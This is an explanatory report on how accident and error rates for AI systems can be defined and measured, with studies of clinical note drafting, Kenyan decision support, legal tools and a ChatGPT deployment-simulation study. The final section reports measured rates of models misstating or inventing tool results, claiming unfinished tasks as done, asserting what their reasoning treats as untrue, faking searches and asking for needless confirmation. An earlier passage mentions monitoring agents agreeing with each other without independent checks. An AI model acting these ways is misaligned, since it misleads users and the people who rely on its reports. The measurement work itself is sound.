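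For harms that do reach a hospital, the CPSC's approach would work if hospitals recorded AI involvement. People with a cut hand mention the saw without being asked, but someone would have to ask overdose patients where they got the dosing information. A modest trial could add that question at a few dozen randomly chosen hospitals, much as the CPSC followed up saw injuries in 2017 to learn whether the guard was on. The trial would measure how often AI was involved, not how often it caused the harm, but it would include people who never complain to the AI company.

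The comparison with medicines fails most clearly because an AI system can change after release, while a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. Patient-years from different countries and decades can therefore all count towards knowledge of one substance. When reports of a reaction suddenly increase, investigators can look for a manufacturing fault, a new off-label use, a change in sales or a burst of publicity. With an AI system, they would also have to ask whether the maker had changed the model.

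## Setting the boundary: rates per task, per domain or per deployment

Medicine keeps separate rates for separate uses. The main proposal for general-purpose AI is to do the same, calculating an accident rate for each use of a model instead of a single rate for the whole model. This makes the rate much easier to define, but someone has to decide where one use ends and another begins, and that decision also affects who can calculate the rate.

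### One chatbot at three levels

Suppose an airline builds a customer-service chatbot on a language model rented from an AI company. The simplest measure is the model's error rate on one task, such as answering a refund question when given the refund policy. Anyone with access to the model can run that test and publish the result.

The rate for a whole domain, such as customer service, covers conversations at every airline, bank and shop that uses the model to answer customers. Only the AI company handles all of those conversations, and its contracts may forbid it to read many of them. A regulator or trade body could also publish the rate if the firms sent it figures based on the same definitions.

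The airline's chatbot is a deployment, and the airline is the natural one to publish its rate because it has the conversations and learns some of what happened afterwards. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the passenger learned from airline employees that the airline did not allow claims after travel. An airline that reads its complaints can find chatbot errors like this, while the company that made the model may never hear of them.

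The three error rates could easily be 1% on the test, which supplies the right policy, 3% with real customers, who ask messier questions, and 6% at this airline, whose website might have two pages that contradict each other. The 6% is the most useful figure to a passenger, but the airline can't tell from it whether to switch models, because a better model would still be reading contradictory pages.

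Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, argues for focusing on deployments, partly because companies that rent a model cannot inspect how its maker built it. The paper separates severity, which is how bad a model's behaviour can be in general, from risk, which depends on each deployment's users, information and procedures. Testers can assess severity by probing the model in conversation. A dangerous answer scores worse if it appears in ordinary use than if someone has to trick the model into giving it.

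Some organisations publish figures for their own deployments. GOV.UK Chat is a British government chatbot that answers questions from official guidance, and its latest version runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy has risen from 76% to 90%, and the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If both figures apply to the same questions, the chatbot answers about 79 of every 100 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and leaves 12 unanswered. The developers could probably raise the accuracy figure by making the chatbot decline more hard questions.

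Assessors fail any answer that falls short of the standards for published guidance, often because it covers only part of the question, so the 10% of answers that are inaccurate are not accidents. The 90% is also an average over all topics. Even a single deployment covers several domains, and someone filling in a tax return needs the rate for tax. LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people on low incomes, tried the chatbot on common tax questions in May 2026 and found some encouraging results and some limitations.

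### Khlaaf's operational design domain

Khlaaf proposes extending the operational design domain from driving to AI in general, which provides a way to write a boundary down. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* divides the domain into five categories, and the last column of the table applies them to the airline's chatbot.

| Category | What it covers | The airline's chatbot |
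|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Customer service for air travel |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including end users, people whose data the system uses and people who supervise it | Passengers, and staff who take over difficult cases |
| Vector | The part of the system where harm can arise, such as training data, the model or the interface | The policy pages that the chatbot reads |
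| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, language and race | Passengers writing in a second language |
| Assets | What the organisation has to protect, such as data, equipment and money | Booking records and refund money |

Assessors choose an application and work through combinations of the other categories, looking for hazards. For each hazard, they record its source, what triggers it and what it could do. They rate its severity as catastrophic, critical, major or minor, and its likelihood on a five-level scale from frequent to improbable. The two ratings form a hazard risk index, which Khlaaf takes from an American military safety standard. In her template, a skin-cancer classifier that may miss cancers on non-white skin scores 2B (critical and probable). The assessors then propose a change to the system and rate the hazard again, repeating this until no undesirable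 risk remains.

The index helps people decide what to fix first, but it is much coarser than a rate. Khlaaf's "occasional" band runs from one in a thousand to one in ten, so the airline's chatbot would get the same likelihood rating whether it invented a refund rule in 0.2% of conversations or in 8%. The severity classes also depend partly on how many people an error affects. A consequential error is major if it affects a few people and critical if it affects many. A large airline could therefore get a worse severity rating than a small one whose chatbot makes the same mistakes equally often. Someone who wants an accident rate would do better to keep Khlaaf's boundary and replace the likelihood band with a count from the deployment's logs.

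Her method requires someone to describe the domain in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work backwards from recorded data instead. They test the method on an aviation case, and they note that the European aviation regulator's definition of an operational design domain now extends to any AI-based system. The method starts from recorded conditions that count as inside the domain, such as combinations of speed and altitude. It gives a new condition a closeness between 0 and 1 to each recorded one, and combines these into a score:

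α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ)

A condition with a closeness of 0.5 to two recorded points and 0 to the rest scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. When a condition known to be outside the domain scores too high, the method shrinks the reach of the recorded points that contribute most to the score.

A similar approach might suit a chatbot, since its operator has plenty of recorded conversations. But speed and altitude are numbers, and there is no equally natural scale for how far a question about refunds is from one about missed connections. Someone would also have to decide which recorded conversations belonged inside the boundary.

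### Intended purpose

European product law sets the boundary mainly by what the seller says the product is for. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European rules for medical devices use a very similar definition. A company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans must show that the software works for that purpose and then monitor its performance in use.

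An intended purpose is what a provider offers a system for, while an operational design domain is the set of conditions the system can handle. The purpose of the airline's chatbot might be to answer passengers' questions about travel. Its operational design domain might be limited to such questions in English or French, asked while the policy pages are up to date.

The legal definition of intended purpose is hard to apply to a general assistant because its maker offers it for almost anything. DLA Piper (2026) describes the argument that users define such a tool's intended purpose because they choose how to use it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) instead include high-risk uses in a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding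 them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. A customer can also take on a provider's duties by changing the system's purpose, as the airline might if it used its chatbot to rank job applicants. The draft guidelines would not be binding even in their final form.

Intended purpose is an awkward boundary for an accident rate because the company that defines the purpose has the most to gain from a low rate. If an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that it is safe to fly with a blood clot, a rate that covers only questions about travel arrangements excludes the error. The airline could also lower its rate by describing the chatbot's purpose more narrowly, even if passengers used it as before.

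### Pricing by system, sector and use

Insurers face the same choice, and they lose money if they get it wrong. Trout and colleagues argue that frontier AI is too general-purpose and changes too fast for ordinary actuarial methods, which estimate future losses from past ones. By the time an insurer has collected enough claims to set a price, its customers may be using different models for different jobs. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and several co-authors work for insurers, so they have a commercial interest in showing that someone can price the risk.

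They propose to price each customer's system separately:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, and probability is the chance of one per unit of use. Exposure is the volume of use, which they prefer to measure in model calls or tokens rather than estimate from a company's revenue. The next factor adjusts for the system's design and safeguards, and the one after it adjusts for the sector, because they consider the same agent riskier in financial services than in managing a shop's stock. The accumulation factor is a surcharge for the chance that one fault affects many customers at once.

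In an invented example, the airline's chatbot has 2 million conversations a year, one in 10,000 leads to a loss, and the average loss is $650. The expected loss is 200 × $650 = $130,000. Multiplying by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.2 for the sector and 1.25 for accumulation gives $156,000. Dividing by 0.9, for a profit margin of 10%, gives a premium of about $173,000.

Performance tests substitute for the missing loss history. Testers simulate expected use and count how often the system fails, while red teams deliberately try to break it to find the worst it could do. Trout and colleagues point out that two systems built on the same model can fail at very different rates, which an industry average would hide. Tests also measure the current system rather than the older one that produced the claims.

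The probability of a loss is the weakest part of an insurer's estimate. Tests count wrong answers, but insurers pay for losses, and they would normally learn from loss history how often a wrong answer leads to a loss. Still, insurers eventually learn from claims whether their estimates were accurate, and they only need to be right on average over many policies. But a hospital choosing one system needs the rate for that system.

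### Users outside the boundary

Users often ignore a boundary or don't know where it is. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) studies a chatbot for people running a large demonstration network. Specialists asked it to check whether an internet address was reachable, which it could not do. McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that someone got a shopping chatbot on Gap's website to answer questions about Nazi Germany.

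A chatbot can refuse requests outside its assigned job, but models differ greatly in how well they do it. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave 20 freely downloadable models instructions for 21 narrow jobs and then asked them unrelated exam questions. In English, Llama-3.1 8B refused only 25% of these. Mistral 24B refused 99.9%, but it also refused 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer. Qwen-3 235B made the right choice about 99% of the time on both kinds of question. Current models probably do better.

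The best reply is to log use outside the domain as its own category. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats out-of-scope advice as a separate risk to test for, because a documentation tool that recommends a medical treatment may break the rules even if the recommendation is correct. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a router that already labels each request, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer.

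Suppose the airline logs 100,000 conversations. Of the 95,000 about travel, 950 contain an error, a rate of 1%. Of the other 5,000, the chatbot declines 4,500 and answers 500, getting 50 wrong. Its error rate outside its domain is 10% when it answers, which the airline would miss if it counted only travel conversations. However, a chatbot that fails to recognise an off-topic question may also label it as travel, so people need to check a sample of the labels.

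### Too few cases in each group

Every further division leaves fewer cases in each group. Khlaaf lists 17 fields of application and 19 protected characteristics, which already makes 323 combinations. If the 26,000 questions from the GOV.UK Chat pilots were spread evenly over that many groups, each would have about 80.

Real use is spread unevenly across domains. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), health made up 6.5% of conversations among the least active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and jobs and employment made up 1.6%. At that share, if one in a thousand conversations about jobs did harm, the provider would have to examine about 625,000 randomly chosen conversations to expect ten harmful ones about jobs.

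Sampling the rare subjects more heavily helps, as it does for the CPSC's hospitals. Actuaries have another remedy, known as credibility weighting, which blends a small group's own rate with the rate of a larger group:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × larger group's rate

The weight Z rises from 0 towards 1 as the small group accumulates data. If the airline found errors in 6% of the only few hundred conversations it checked, and the rate for customer service is 3%, a Z of 0.25 gives an estimate of 3.75%. This keeps a short run of bad luck from dominating the estimate, but it also understates the error rate of a chatbot that really is worse than the others.

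### Work and harm across several deployments

One job may involve several AI deployments. Suppose a traveller's agent asks the airline's chatbot about a fare, gets a wrong answer and pays through a bank's automated system. The agent's provider, the airline and the bank might each record an accident, or each might leave that to the others. Trout and colleagues describe a study in which two agents each correctly judged a message to be a scam, but then agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they oversaw. Counting each agent's wrong answers would not have detected this failure.

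Waymo's human benchmark, which counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, suggests a way to count accidents that involve more than one deployment. Each deployment could count every accident it was involved in, while an outside body, which would need linked records, counted each accident once. Those records could be the agent traces that Trout and colleagues describe, which can show each tool an agent used, whether it read or changed something, and whether anyone approved the action. But companies may not want to link their traces after an expensive mistake.

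Some harms are too small to see in any one deployment. Suppose 500 employers use the same model to screen 200 applicants each, half of them over 50, and the model lowers the older applicants' chance of an interview from 20% to 19%. With only 100 people in each age group, chance alone often produces a gap of five or six percentage points, so no employer would notice the one-point drop. Across all the employers, each group has 50,000 people, and about 500 older applicants miss out on an interview because of the model. Chance typically produces a gap of only about a quarter of a point in groups that large, so the drop would be visible in figures for the whole domain.

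Pooling logs does not help if the harm never appears in them. If people stop believing genuine recordings because so many fake ones circulate, no company's log will record that loss of trust. European law partly addresses such wider harms by placing duties on model makers. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a related commitment by model providers to decide which of their people oversee, own, monitor and check systemic risks.

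This makes somebody responsible for the harm but provides no denominator for calculating a rate. If surveys or death records can detect the harm at all, the best available figure may be a count per million people, like the one for electrocutions. That figure would not show how much any particular model had contributed.

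## Error rates measured for language models doing one job

Errors are much easier to count when a model does one job in one setting, and researchers have counted them most carefully for clinical notes. The software listens to a visit, or reads a transcript, and drafts the note the doctor would otherwise type. A reviewer can then compare the draft with what the doctor and patient said.

### Drafting clinical notes

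The most detailed error count comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory test of OpenAI's GPT-4, mostly on mock primary care consultations. The researchers worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, changing the instructions or the sequence of steps. Two doctors checked each sentence of a note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

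Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, meaning information that the transcript didn't support. The doctors rated 84 of these (44%) as major, because they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The doctors also found that 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) were clinically relevant but missing from the notes. They rated 17% of these omissions as major.

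The average note had 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations, or nine omissions for every hallucination. The omission percentage is only a little more than twice the hallucination percentage because omissions are measured against the transcripts, which are much longer than the notes used to measure hallucinations.

The overall rate of 1.47% is also an average over experiments with very different results. One produced three hallucinations in its 25 notes and another produced 54, although both used the same model. The experiment with 54, which accounts for more than a quarter of all the hallucinations, had the model first break the transcript into separate facts, a step meant to organise the clinical details more precisely. The company was still trying out the designs included in the average, and it rejected some of them. In one experiment clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and their notes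 had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

The best figures for real visits come from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an AI tool to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found hallucinations in 11.5% of the rated drafts and omissions in 18%. Another 9.3% contained something from the visit that the tool had included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person.

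The doctors also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error scored 4 or 5, which meant a risk of serious harm. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes.

With only 19 cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 8%, and that accounts only for chance. The doctors were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. In their review of generative AI in hospital paperwork, *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, Wang and Wang (2026) warn that such small samples do not estimate universal error rates. They also cite a Japanese hospital where 9 of 11 sampled discharge summaries had an error that a therapist needed to catch.

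The 5.3% rate applies to drafts, which doctors are supposed to correct before signing. In the software vendor's editing records for 960 notes, doctors had left 15% unchanged. If drafts with a potentially serious error were as likely as any others to be left unchanged, about eight in every 1,000 notes would enter the medical record unedited and with such an error. The real figure could be lower, because doctors who spot a dangerous mistake will fix it, or higher, because they may edit one paragraph and miss the mistake in the next. Taylor and colleagues rated only the drafts, so their pilot doesn't show which. As Wang and Wang point out, a low editing rate can mean that the drafts are good or that people aren't reading them carefully.

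### From sentences to notes

A rate per sentence always looks smaller than a rate per note, because a note has many sentences. If each sentence has the same chance p of containing an error, and errors occur independently, the share of notes with at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of sentences in a note. With a 1.47% error rate and 20 sentences, this gives 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged 29 sentences, which gives 35%. A company could advertise the first figure and a critic could quote the last, and both would be describing the same notes.

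The Davis doctors found hallucinations in only 11.5% of their drafts, about a third of what the formula predicts. One likely reason is that errors aren't independent. If the software mishears the name of a drug, it may repeat the mistake in the history, the medication list and the plan, putting three wrong sentences in one note. The share of notes containing the 191 hallucinated sentences could be anywhere from under 2% to 42%, and it can't be worked out from the total alone.

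The set-up could also explain the gap. In the experiment with three hallucinations, at most three of the 25 notes, or 12%, can have contained one, which is very close to the Davis figure. This may be a coincidence, but it shows that a well-designed workflow could produce the lower rate even with the same model.

The reviewers also worked differently. Asgari's doctors compared notes with transcripts sentence by sentence. The Davis doctors reviewed notes from their own visits, typically about four hours later, and usually spent less than a minute on the survey form. They would probably notice a wrong drug but might overlook a wrong detail about a patient's job.

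This difference matters even more for omissions. The mock consultations had about 110 transcript sentences each. If omissions were independent, a 3.45% omission rate would put at least one in 98% of notes. The Davis doctors reported omissions in 18% of notes, but they were asked about information they would have included themselves, which is a less demanding standard than checking every line of a transcript.

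A third study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), counted errors differently, by the share of summaries that contained them. GPT-4 summarised doctors' notes from 100 real emergency visits, in a test where no patient's care depended on the summaries. Reviewers found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%.

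| Study | Material | Counted per | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Mock consultations, in the laboratory | Sentence | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| The same, converted | As above, if errors were independent | Note | About 35% | About 98% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Real visits, in live use | Draft note | 11.5% | 18% |
| Williams and colleagues | Real emergency records, in the laboratory | Summary | 42% | 47% |

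Part of the 42% came from the experiment itself. The hospital had removed identifying details from the records to protect patients' privacy, and GPT-4 sometimes made up the missing details. These additions accounted for 15 of the 48 hallucinations that the reviewers classified. A hospital using the same model on its own complete records wouldn't have that problem, though it might have others.

Most of the errors were also fairly harmless. A doctor scored each one's potential harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death), and the average was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more. The worst was in a summary that attributed a patient's symptoms to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

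According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries written by language models, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between systems, but much of it can come from differences in the unit of measurement and the method of checking. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which had analysed the risk to patients.

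### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

Errors in advice about diagnosis and treatment can harm patients more directly than errors in notes, which may never affect anyone's treatment. The largest body of evidence on such advice comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but are not physicians. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the medical record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician can choose to read, and red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge.

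*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across 15 clinics. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, and OpenAI paid for it. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

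In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. Based on the paper's other figures, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to about 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to about 50%.

A treatment error, found in half of all visits, means a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 for what the clinician wrote down. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance, so the absolute rates are quite uncertain. The comparison between clinicians with and without the tool is more reliable, because the same panel judged both groups and didn't know which was which. However, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a reviewer who sees only the notes may give a fuller record a better score even if the patient got the same care.

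The study looked for harm in two ways. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Penda's staff also filed 12 patient-safety reports, seven in the AI group and five in the other, including one death in each group. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice created a new danger. In three of the seven AI-group cases, they judged that the tool's warnings could have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen or followed them. In another three, the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative.

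Twelve reports in nearly 40,000 visits is about one per 3,300 visits, but this isn't an accident rate for AI Consult. The figure covers both groups, includes near misses, and depends on staff noticing a problem and reporting it.

### How often the advice itself was harmful

Korom and colleagues measured how well clinicians worked with the tool, not how often the tool itself was wrong. Reviews of its first version, which gave advice only when a clinician asked for it, did measure the tool's own mistakes, but they reached different results. Penda's own quality team checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in 99 of them. The remaining case had too little documentation to judge.

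Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, then reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. Their physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8%. If Penda's team would have objected to the same share, the chance of its finding none in 99 cases would have been about one in 3,000, so bad luck in the sampling is a poor explanation. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards or saw different advice. If Penda's team would have objected only to the 2.5% of outputs that the later reviewers called major safety concerns, the chance of finding none rises to about 8%.

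The later review also did more than most studies to trace what happened after the tool gave its advice. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared at least partly in the clinician's final record. The researchers then checked what had happened to the patients and found no adverse outcomes. In 118 consultations, the review credited the tool with reducing or removing a risk in the clinician's original notes. On these figures, the tool helped more often than it misled, but both counts depend on physicians' judgements of what could have happened.

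In the same 1,469 consultations, the tool's management advice agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time. A buyer who saw only that figure would have expected far fewer harmful recommendations than one in 13. An answer can follow the guideline for the condition it discusses and still leave out a dangerous alternative diagnosis. Such omissions were the second most common kind of harmful output, after inappropriate medication.

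Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, use these results to argue that high average performance can hide harm in less common cases. They are right that the 7.8% was hard to predict from the 99%. But the 7.8% is a rate of bad advice, and the follow-up found no patients who were worse off for it. Their main objection is to AI that decides how urgently patients need care with little or no clinician involvement, and they say that tools for clinicians are not their concern. Their argument does mean that nobody should use the Kenyan figures to support an unsupervised version, because clinicians rejected or ignored 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations.

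### A trial that counted patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. The trial followed the comparison by Korom and colleagues and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

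Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. Some clinics contributed many more patients to one group than to the other, so the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large increase in treatment failures is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't show that the tool prevented any.

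The clinicians with the tool again had better records, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but the trial detected no improvement in patients' health. Perhaps many of the errors made no difference because most patients recovered anyway, or the benefit was too small for the trial to detect.

Severe harm was even rarer, with 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths. An independent review attributed none of them to the tool. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or were hospitalised, compared with 17 in the other group. The researchers report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events this rare.

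### Law, transcription and news

Error rates outside medicine have similar problems of definition, and most come from tests rather than from real use.

Legal research tools search a database of cases and statutes and write an answer with citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4 in 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. The questions included traps such as false premises, so these rates don't measure how often the tools hallucinate in ordinary legal work.

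A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, but it failed to give a complete answer to more than 60%. Roughly four in ten of the answers it did give were therefore hallucinations. Two products can hallucinate on the same share of all questions and still differ a lot in how far a lawyer can trust their answers.

These results are now out of date for the products tested. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI reported that several AI tools, including ChatGPT, answered about 80% of its legal research questions accurately, compared with 71% for the lawyers in its comparison. The remaining 20% or so is not an updated hallucination rate, because Vals AI asked different questions and graded them differently. Its report does include a human baseline, which the earlier study lacked. An error rate of about 20% looks bad for a legal reference book, but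 fairly good compared with the lawyers' 29%.

Speech transcription has a much lower error rate, but it is measured per audio segment, a much smaller unit. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of segments. They judged that 38% of these inventions could be harmful, for example by adding violence that nobody had mentioned. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and in 1.2% from other speakers. OpenAI has since released newer transcription models, so the 1% figure shouldn't be applied to current products. The difference between speakers is a reason to test each new model on the people who will use it, because a hospital for stroke patients may see more errors than an ordinary office.

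The largest test for news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was missing, misleading or incorrect sourcing, found in 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. The 20% figure suits someone who cares only about false information, but a broadcaster worried about words wrongly attributed to it has good reason to use the larger one. In the BBC's own share of the answers, the rate of significant problems was 37%, down from 51% in a test a few months earlier.

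Even for a single job, the error rate can depend on how partly correct answers are counted. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* evaluates another Kenyan medical tool and reports that experts rated 75% of its recommendations correct and 15% partly correct. The tool's error rate is 10% if partly correct advice counts as a success and 25% if it doesn't.

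### One model, several error rates

The 18 experiments by Asgari and colleagues show how much an error rate can change when only the instructions and workflow change. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* found a similar effect in recommendations for stroke treatment. The average hallucination rate was 33.6% for language models working alone and 20.6% when they worked in a system that divided the task among several AI agents.

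Error rates also depend on who is using the system. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an experiment in which three language models identified the right medical condition in 94.9% of written scenarios. When 1,298 members of the public described the same kinds of problem to the models, they identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without AI help. The models often mentioned the right condition during the conversation, but people didn't use it in their final decision. Taking the first figure as the success rate of a medical chatbot would overstate it by about 60 percentage points, even if the test itself was perfectly accurate.

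At Penda, the tool's effect on treatment errors depended partly on how clinicians were trained and partly on how fast the software ran. During the first month of the comparison by Korom and colleagues, clinicians with the tool made only 4% fewer treatment errors, which could have been chance. Many were ignoring the red warnings, and some warnings arrived too late because the system slowed down when a lot of clinicians used it at once. Penda made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how often they left serious warnings unresolved. The reduction in treatment errors then reached 13%, although the underlying model was still GPT-4o.

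The choice of cases can have a similar effect. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test of an automated primary care service whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 cases. That figure included only cases in which the system was sufficiently confident. In the excluded cases, agreement was 87%. The higher figure is useful as long as the service sends every uncertain case to a doctor, but it would no longer apply if a clinic removed the confidence check.

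All of these rates apply to a deployment rather than a model. When the use is bounded, a hospital or law firm can publish the rate with the relevant details, including who reviews the output and which cases the system handles.

### The cost of counting errors and harm

A bounded use can therefore have a real error rate, and measuring one takes fairly little work. The Davis doctors typically needed 38 seconds to fill in the survey for a note, so the 356 ratings took roughly four hours, not counting the time to read the drafts. Wang and Wang recommend that hospitals decide what to divide the error count by before they launch a tool, and reassess that choice when the model, the medical specialty or the reviewers' duties change. To be reasonably sure of detecting that an update had halved the 5.3% rate of potentially serious errors, a hospital would need to rate about 850 notes before the update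 and 850 after it, which is manageable for a large hospital.

Measuring harm takes far longer than measuring errors. At the pace of the Kenyan trial, enrolling 100,000 patients would take nearly two and a half years. By then Penda would probably have replaced the model, so the trial would have measured the safety of one no longer in use. The rates that organisations can keep up to date are mostly rates of errors in drafts and advice, which a person may still catch.

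## Rates measured across all the conversations of a general assistant

A note-writing tool does one job, so a hospital can say in advance what counts as an error. ChatGPT's users can ask for anything, but OpenAI stores many of their conversations and can grade a random sample without first listing the uses. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported doing this on a large scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They measured how often ChatGPT misbehaved in 20 different ways and tried to forecast the rates for new models before release.

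### Replaying conversations with a new model

The method, deployment simulation, starts with real conversations between users and the current model. The researchers pick user messages at random and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind on the list, another language model with fixed instructions grades the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader grades the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

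These rates divide the number of flagged replies (the events) by the number of sampled replies (the exposure), so both counts come from the same logs. They are misbehaviour rates rather than accident rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories are content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine concern the model's own conduct and are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task it hasn't done.

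The team publicly filed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release in March 2026. It then improved the simulation and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models are retrospective, so the GPT-5.4 results deserve the most weight.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table gives six of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

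| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

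Misreported tool results, in the first row, became three times as common, and the forecast was impressively close, within 5% of the new rate. The forecast for calculator hacking, in the last row, was badly wrong. Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. It was forecast to become much rarer but became three times as common, at 21 times the forecast rate.

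Across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a release, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some of these behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate well with the measured rates.

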